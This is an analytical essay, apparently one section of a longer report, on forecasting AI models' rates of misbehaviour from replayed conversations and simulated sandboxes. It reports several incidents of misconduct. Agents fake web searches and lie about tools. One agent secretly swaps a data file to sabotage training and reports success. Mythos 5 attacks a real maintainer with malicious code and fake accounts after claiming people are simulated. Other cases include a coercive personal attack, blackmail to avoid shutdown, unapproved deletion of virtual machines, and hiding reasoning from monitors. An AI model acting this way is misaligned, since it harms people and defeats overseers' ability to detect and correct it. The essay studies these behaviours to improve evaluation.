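|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
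| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools. It came within 5% of the actual rate, which tripled with GPT-5.4. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. It predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate tripled.

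*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all three models, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of behaviour and model.

The correlation is less informative than it looks because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate strongly with the observed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecast and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

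### Whether a behaviour becomes more or less common

A company deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know what will get worse. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's challenging prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those without challenging prompts, replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

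The two methods differ on only five of the 13 cases, three on extremism and two on violent wrongdoing. The prompts always gave a tie on extremism. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and the prompts seven times.

Both methods missed one large change. They predicted that sexual content would fall between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers. For the 14 smaller changes, the replays got the direction right eight times and the prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. These errors matter less, because a company would rarely delay a release over a change from 11.3 to 11.4.

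### Against the assumption that nothing changes

Before measuring GPT-5.4's real behaviour, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their forecast would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each prediction *p* by how surprising it made the real count:

*L*(*p*) = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where *K* is the number of flagged answers among the *N* sampled after release. A lower score is better. The forecast had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The test of the hypothesis gave *p* = 0.66, so there is no evidence that the forecast was the better of the two.

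This result depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The scoring rule penalises a twofold error on fabricated facts about 70 times as much as one on extremism, because fabricated facts are about 70 times as common. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted strongly against the forecast, lying about tools counted strongly for it, and the other 17 behaviours nearly cancelled each other out. Excluding fabricated facts alone would have put the forecast ahead. That matters because OpenAI has since said that its judge for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

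The forecast predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a fixed bias in the simulation. When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is a nearly perfect prediction, and any bias in the simulation makes the forecast worse. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change, so nobody can tell in advance when the forecast will be more accurate than the old rate.

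A simple correction might help. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations, and the judge flagged harassment in 37.6 of 100,000 simulated answers, although the real rate was 56.0. The simulation evidently produces too little harassment. For GPT-5.4 it gave 36.5, or 3% less than for GPT-5.2. Taking 3% off GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54.4, which has an error of 1.2 instead of 1.7. In symbols, the corrected forecast is

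*r*(old) × *r*(new→old) / *r*(old→old),

where *r*(old) is the old model's real rate and *r*(new→old) is the rate when the new model replays the old one's conversations.

For the nine kinds of disallowed content for which the study gives all the numbers, this correction has a median error of 1.25, compared with 1.4 for assuming no change and 1.5 for the original forecast. Nine behaviours and one release are too few to rely on, and finding a correction that works is easy once the results are known. But the correction needs only data available before release, so a developer could register it in advance for the next model.

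The forecast compared more favourably with estimates based on the challenging prompts. To turn scores on those prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to the results of three earlier models and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. The forecast was closer to the real rate for six of nine behaviours (*p* = 0.047). However, three points are very few for fitting a line. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

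### A forecast revised after the release

The forecast for GPT-5.4 only partly meets Rykiel's standard of coming before the data. Williams and colleagues registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. By then the model had been in public use for about six weeks, and the conversations used for the comparison, from 12 to 26 March, already existed. No one on the team looked at the measured rates until 21 April. OpenAI's summary calls the predictions preregistered, which is true of both versions, but only the first was made before the conversations took place.

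After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. One had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made assuming no change look like a much worse guess. Correcting both mistakes weakened the results for their own method, and they published all three versions. The table gives the *p*-values. A small *p*-value is evidence that the forecast was better.

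| Version | Against assuming no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, simulation improved | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecast made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The better result against the challenging prompts came from a simulation that the team improved afterwards, and they produced its final version after seeing the outcome. Williams and colleagues say this result should not be called confirmatory. Keeping the team blind to the real rates was a sensible precaution that makes deliberate tuning unlikely, but a forecast that a company can still revise six weeks into a release cannot help it decide whether to release.

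One pre-release estimate is public. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000 answers. The rate measured later was 63.4 per 100,000, about 1.4 times the estimate. The improved simulation gave 36.5 per 100,000, which was further off.

### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody listed

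The forecast covers only the behaviours on the list, so the researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 0.003%. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour.

That calculation assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, but there is little evidence that it does. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in these four releases. However, this behaviour was unusually common with that model, and the researchers already knew about it. A subtler behaviour could appear a hundred times without an automated reader flagging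 it as a problem.

### Two sources of error

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 had been released and then had it replay conversations from its own users. With *r*(5.4) for the real rate, the total error splits into two factors:

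*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first bracket compares rates for the same model and environment on different conversations, so it measures the error from the conversation mix. The second compares the replay rate with the rate in real use, for the same model and kind of conversation, so it measures the error from the environment. The two errors can cancel. If older conversations double the simulated rate and a faulty environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

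The environment caused the largest forecasting errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated answers with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking happens through the browser tool, so even a small difference in how the model receives that tool could plausibly suppress it.

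OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. That seems right for chat. Before a release, a company can measure the environment error by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with the real ones.

The small error from the conversation mix is harder to generalize, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products with many of the same users. When a company lets a model do new things, such as send email or work unattended overnight, people will bring it tasks that appear nowhere in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such changes. They also think they should have used more recent conversations, since the GPT-5.2 ones ended almost six weeks before the period they were trying to predict.

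### Coding agents

Everything so far concerns chat, where the simulation supplies a single answer and, at most, a few tool results. A coding agent's answer can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. Williams and colleagues used a discriminator to check the realism of the replays of about 120,000 Codex sessions, in which an emulator wrote the tool replies. These replays are simulated sandboxes in the full sense, although they start from real work.

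To check the environment, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay sessions it had originally handled, and a judge compared how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred in the simulated and real versions. According to OpenAI, the two sets of rates were "just about" within each other's error bars. This is the most direct evidence so far that emulated tools can reproduce an agent's rate of misbehaviour in real use.

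Replaying an agent's own session is also the easiest version of the test, because the agent will often make the same calls again and the emulator can then copy the recorded replies. When a new model makes different calls, the emulator has to invent more of the replies, and Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less. The replay also begins at the user's last message, after the older agent has done the earlier work. If the storage agent's predecessor had already asked which folders the firm needs, the new agent would start with the answer, and the replay could not show whether it would have asked.

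Estimates of rare misbehaviour are imprecise even in a sample this large. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI grades misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Only 0.01% of replayed sessions reached level 3 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 120,000 sessions would contain about 12 cases, and a count of 12 is compatible with a true average from about 6 to 21. A twofold difference between two models could therefore go undetected.

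OpenAI also tested whether its judge would detect a kind of agent misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. It took examples at level 3 and deleted the matching category from the judge's instructions. The judge still rated 95% of the examples level 2 or higher, but fewer than half level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed many of these examples.

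### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts but has had trouble checking them. In April 2026 it forecast that GPT-5.5 would produce 56 harassing answers per 100,000. By July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to make such checks a priority.

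The measured rate of harassment can depend heavily on how it is measured. In the new simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the next generation, had a rate of 8.6 harassing answers per 100,000, which was not significantly different from GPT-5.5's. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 therefore probably comes from the changed procedure, not from a better model. The plan to freeze the judge and measure again works only if a company also freezes the rest of the procedure, or at least keeps a working copy of the old one.

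OpenAI compared simulated rates for GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated rates for GPT-5.5, so that any bias common to both would cancel. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of answers instead of 0.05%), about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of behaviours, so with 20 behaviours, one or two significant changes could be due to chance. The median environment error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be noise.

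The same card contains the closest thing to a forecast of agent behaviour checked against real use. Replays of coding sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, it "saw increases of similar magnitude". In one real session, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, picked three others without asking, and later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. The storage agent's deletion of the finance backup closely resembles this case.

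The agreement is encouraging, but the text of OpenAI's card gives no figures for the real increase. Some of the replayed sessions also came from employees' use of a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol, so that use had begun before the forecast was complete. An outsider can't tell whether anyone wrote the forecast down before seeing the real rate.

In a larger comparison, reported in the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 coding tasks. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's continuations at level 3 or higher, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. If chance is the only source of error, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. On 50,319 tasks, the smaller GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66. That is a 36% reduction, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 57%.

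Other problems may matter more than sampling error. The judge relies on the agent's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Some flags could therefore be missing because the judge no longer sees the misbehaviour. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Chat replays with GPT-5.2 had no such gap. OpenAI treats these results as an extra signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers, whose tasks are different.

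OpenAI does not seem to have published figures comparing a forecast of agent behaviour with what happened after a release. For chat, one full comparison exists, for GPT-5.4.

### What outside evaluators can do without the logs

Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replay 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with the real rates in ChatGPT.

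Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an average error means a forecast of about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and 17.5 or 6 with private data. WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old and came from people using much weaker models.

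Forecast accuracy varies widely between behaviours, which the average does not show. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replays of WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. But for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such data include nothing like an office manager asking an agent to deal with a full disk before a deadline.

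Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's reasoning either, so the researchers repeated the test with a judge that saw only the answers and tool calls. Williams and colleagues found that the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a clear increase for concealed uncertainty, with the error roughly tripling, since a judge can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

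These figures are probably the best an outsider could hope for. OpenAI's researchers ran the WildChat replays through the company's own systems, with the same safety software as ChatGPT, while an outsider would have to use whatever interface the developer sells. More importantly, they could measure the error only because they had the private rates for comparison. Someone who replays WildChat with another company's model cannot tell whether the resulting estimate is off by a factor of 2 or 20. WildChat also came from ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than others. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test public data against their own records.

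Sheahan and Carroll also tested other companies' models in a simpler experiment. Fifteen models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri's auditor generates elaborate scenarios about deception and sabotage, while WildChat consists largely of brief everyday questions.

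The agreement could mean that everyday answers reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that it could arise because common faults, such as complying too readily or making things up, largely determine Petri's overall score. Newer models also tend to do better on both tests, which can produce a high rank correlation by itself. In any of these cases, Petri's separate scores for rare, serious misbehaviour are a better guide to it than the overall ranking. The judge may also give higher scores to models from its own family. Replacing it with o3 changed the order of only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

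Better public data would narrow the gap, particularly recordings of long sessions with tools from people who agree to share them. A company could also let outsiders check its forecasts without showing them any conversations. OpenAI already uses reviews of its methods as one form of outside testing. Such a reviewer could receive the forecast and a copy of the frozen procedure before the release, choose the weeks to measure, and afterwards ask only for the number of answers and the number of flags. This would give Sargent's independent third party a practical role with little loss of privacy, and it would establish whether the forecast was made before the release.

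## From an unsafe action in a test to harm in the world

Even a perfect forecast of how often an agent will misbehave is not enough to predict how much harm it will do. The storage agent may try to delete a folder without having permission, a colleague may restore the folder within the hour, or the contents may be worthless. To estimate harm, an evaluator also has to estimate how often unsafe actions succeed, how often someone reverses them, and how much damage the rest do. A sandbox can supply only some of these numbers.

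### The path from action to harm

The share of tasks that end in harm is

*h* = *u* × *a* × *m*,

where *u* is the share of tasks in which the agent attempts an unsafe action, *a* is the chance that it then has the permission it needs, and *m* is the chance that nobody stops or reverses the action.

The storage agent's failure rate in deployment was 0.2% after correcting for the mix of tasks. Suppose its account has the necessary permission in 30% of those failures, and nobody prevents the deletion or restores the files in 25% of the cases where it has permission. The rate of harm is then 0.2% × 30% × 25%, or 0.015%. In 10,000 tasks, the agent would on average attempt a destructive action 20 times, have permission six times, and do lasting damage 1.5 times.

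The last factor is the severity of the harm. If a harmful deletion costs a firm $20,000 on average, the expected damage is $3 per task. But the average would also be about $20,000 if 99 of every 100 losses were $1,000 and the other was $1.9 million. A company that reviewed 20 past incidents would then have an 82% chance of finding no large loss, in which case it would estimate the average at $1,000.

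The same agent can cause very different amounts of harm. If every customer let the storage agent delete anything, *a* would rise to 100% and harmful deletions would rise from 1.5 to 5 in 10,000 tasks, but the sandbox result would stay the same.

Multiplying averages from separate sources can also mislead, because firms that are careless about permissions are often careless about backups. Suppose half of the unsafe attempts happen at careful firms, where *a* is 10% and *m* is 5%, and half at careless ones, where *a* is 50% and *m* is 45%. The simple averages are still 30% and 25%, but the rate of harm is 2.3 in 10,000. Most agents that have permission work for careless firms, so the average of *m* should give those firms more weight, which raises it to 38%.

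| Factor | What a simulated sandbox can show | What depends on the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe attempts | How often the agent makes them in the scenarios tested | How often those situations arise |
| Permission | Whether the agent looks for a way around a missing permission | Which files, accounts and payments the customer opens to it |
| Nobody stops or reverses it | Whether a monitor flags the transcript, and whether the agent admits the action when asked | Whether anyone reads the alert or asks, and whether backups exist |
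| Severity | Very little, since the scenario's writer invents the stakes | What the lost files, money or trust were worth |

Scenario writers often decide for themselves whether safety checks are in place and whether anyone questions the agent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Petri run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project that it objected to. It secretly swapped a data file so that a training run would have no effect, then reported the run as a success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked whether its summary had left out any changes. The safety checks were off in this scenario, and the auditor wrote the leader's question. The run is evidence that the agent confesses when asked directly, but whether anyone would ask depends on the team.

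Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* separates some of these steps. The company argues separately that the expected harm from misalignment it knows about is low and that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm. It also distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones, which makes sense because backups help only against reversible threats.

### How much a clean record proves

For the most serious failures, an evaluator usually hopes to see none at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

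(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs.

Published tests are far smaller. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent doing a security exercise could attack an unrelated software project. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in 500. The formula gives bounds of 1% and 0.6%. But these runs repeated the same 100 scenarios, three times for Claude Opus 5.5 and five times for GPT-5.5. If the scenario largely determines the outcome, each model has only about 100 independent results, and both bounds rise to about 3%. In the sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues used, ten models showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs each. The bound for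 each of those models is 14%, and it applies only to that scenario.

These bounds account only for chance. If the emulator or the judge hides half of all failures, the bound doubles. If the agent recognizes 99% of the runs as tests and never fails in those, 300,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.1%, a hundred times the nominal bound. If the scenarios omit a situation that makes up 0.1% of real tasks, and the agent fails in a tenth of those, that situation alone causes one failure in 10,000 tasks, ten times the nominal bound.

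GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, the two models with clean records, illustrate this. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, not harm or the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such a model could misbehave more often where doing so is easier. In that case *u* depends on *a*, and a bound from a sandbox full of obstacles would not hold for an agent with wide permissions. Opus 5.5 mostly gave better reasons for stopping, but the newer Claude models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Claude Mythos 5 did.

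Oversampling risky situations can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose they make up 0.5% of real tasks and the agent fails only in them. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator has to show that the agent fails in less than 0.2% of risky situations, which takes about 1,500 runs without a failure instead of 300,000. This reduction depends on knowing how common risky situations are. If they actually make up 2% of tasks, the same runs support a bound of only 4 in 100,000. It also depends on the agent almost never failing on routine tasks. The storage agent's 0.1% failure rate on routine tasks would alone exceed the target a hundredfold.

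Safeguards can also reduce the number of clean runs needed. With *a* at 30% and *m* at 25%, a limit of one *harmful event* in 100,000 tasks allows about 13 unsafe attempts in 100,000, which about 22,500 clean runs would support. The evaluator then has to defend two more estimates, *a* and *m*. If *m* is really 50%, the bound on harm is twice the calculated value.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

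Cases in which agents have acted on real systems help show what sandboxes miss. One of the best documented began as a test in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The model could therefore reach real systems outside the simulated network.

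Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's assessment, explains that the task's instructions also mistakenly ruled out the route the testers had meant the agent to take. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the agent then submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and the institute reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

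Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs of the exercise. Across all the models that attempted it, the institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Red Sky Alliance, a security site, notes that the institute calls this a count, not a rate. One misconfigured exercise can't show how often the model takes such actions elsewhere.

The agent made the attempt and the test setup gave it access, so only the last barrier on the path to harm was left. The maintainer could catch the code because GitHub, which hosts the project, doesn't run checks on a newcomer's contribution until a maintainer approves them. An outside developer also tried some of the agent's code in isolation and warned the maintainers. But one stopped attempt is weak evidence about whether the next would be stopped, since the formula for clean runs still gives an upper bound of 95% on *m*.

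Anthropic says that its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but other monitoring might have missed it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning contained false justifications for it. The mistaken belief that leads an agent to act can also make a monitor less likely to flag the action, so *u* and *m* may rise together.

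### Replaying the incident with simulated tools

UK AISI and Anthropic both replayed the run without internet access. In UK AISI's replays, Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier work that an agent receives when its transcript becomes too long. Each clarification stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the internet was real. The agent continued for up to 50 turns while a version of Petri wrote the tool replies.

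The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications in place. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, after about four clarifications it answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An evaluator who had only asked questions would have concluded that the agent understood its limits. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

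Most of the other models tested also continued attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human programmers also have such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that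 let the agent carry on with its task. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", but they had no access to the training process and could not establish what caused it.

Anthropic's replays suggest that a warning has more effect before an attack begins than during it. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%. In replays from the middle or late stages of the attack, the model stopped on its own in 2% of cases, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects that a kind of "momentum" kept the model going.

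The two sets of replays are compatible, since UK AISI intervened when the agent was already about to submit the code. But the warnings also differed in form. Anthropic's early edit put the concern into the model's own reasoning, while UK AISI added facts to a summary. An experiment that varied the timing and form of the warning separately could show which made the difference.

Both organizations used language models to write the tool replies, so their results share the weaknesses of other simulated sandboxes. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model recognized the simulation so often. Starting from a real transcript makes the situation realistic, but each replay then covers a single unusual situation. The percentages describe what Mythos 5 does once it is in that situation, not how often it gets there.

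In the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that real people were simulated and attacked them. This weakens a common reason for dismissing sandbox failures, which is that an agent that misbehaves after calling its surroundings simulated would have behaved well in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. Their advice is sound for showing that a failure can happen, but a failure rate measured in a sandbox is still an unreliable estimate of the rate in use, because agents probably suspect a simulation far more often in tests.

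### What the earlier tests had covered

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its pre-release tests had found the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity showed awareness that these actions were transgressive. But Anthropic also rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on transcript length before they were finished. Even so, the two models seem to differ greatly on this kind of failure, despite their similar overall ratings.

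According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had not seen such manipulation of real people in any previous incident or internal evaluation. Yet the institute's scenarios, which ran on Petri with emulated tools, readily produced the attacks, so simulated tools were evidently good enough to expose the failure. Earlier testing more likely missed it because nobody had tried a scenario with open internet access, no permitted solution and a stranger's project that looked like the way in.

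Such scenarios are hard to think of in advance because they begin with someone's mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security evaluations. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Evaluators write scenarios that describe the intended environment, so they leave out errors that nobody has noticed. One remedy is to deliberately write scenarios in which the instructions contradict the environment.

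### Harm from agents in ordinary use

Agents have also done damage outside tests. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a personal agent broad permissions. After a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The attack damaged his reputation, a kind of harm that few sandboxes are designed to measure.

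A year earlier, Anthropic's researchers had reported similar behavior in simulated tests, where models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Those tests correctly showed that an agent might coerce a person who stood in its way. Because the simulated agents faced shutdown, a reader of the results could reasonably have expected coercion only when the stakes for the agent were extreme, but the real agent had only failed to get some code accepted.

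OpenAI reported a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, deleted the wrong virtual machines. This case fits existing tests more closely, because ToolEmu already included cases that test for this kind of risky guess. But no test could determine whether this user's work had a backup.

### Hindsight and incomplete records

Such comparisons are open to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Sandboxes have produced so many kinds of failure that nearly any incident will resemble one of them. Suppose researchers have reported 200 kinds of failure and ten of them later occur in deployment. Someone who looks only at those ten will find that every one had already appeared in a test, even though only 5% of the reported kinds have occurred in deployment.

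The warning about reckless actions in the Mythos 5 system card would fit many different incidents, and it did not lead UK AISI to expect this one. In a statement quoted by the security news site Cyber Daily, the institute said the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It also said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against manipulating people. UK AISI wrote its 100 scenarios after the incident, so reproducing the attack in them was not a prediction. A fair test of foresight would use forecasts of the failure, its setting and its approximate rate, made before any incident.

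It would also need better records of what did happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from security evaluations and found three incidents. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but it too relied on a language model, which may miss incidents.

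Developers keep complete transcripts of their own tests, but even they can be slow to discover an unsafe action. Bot Mutiny reports that it took two months to detect and report a case in which a Claude model under test had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. A small firm whose agent deletes a folder may never find out why the folder is gone, and if it does, it has little reason to publish the case. Public cases therefore tend to be those that were dramatic or affected someone willing to complain.

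Incident records also rarely include the number of tasks the agents performed, so nobody can turn incident counts into rates. They tend to omit failed attempts too. For the storage agent, a list of harms would contain 1.5 harmful deletions per 10,000 tasks and omit the other 18.5 attempts, which permissions, colleagues or backups made harmless. A second agent that makes only two attempts per 10,000 tasks, but works for firms where 75% of attempts cause harm, would have the same record. If the two agents swapped customers, the first would cause 15 harmful deletions per 10,000 tasks and the second 0.15.
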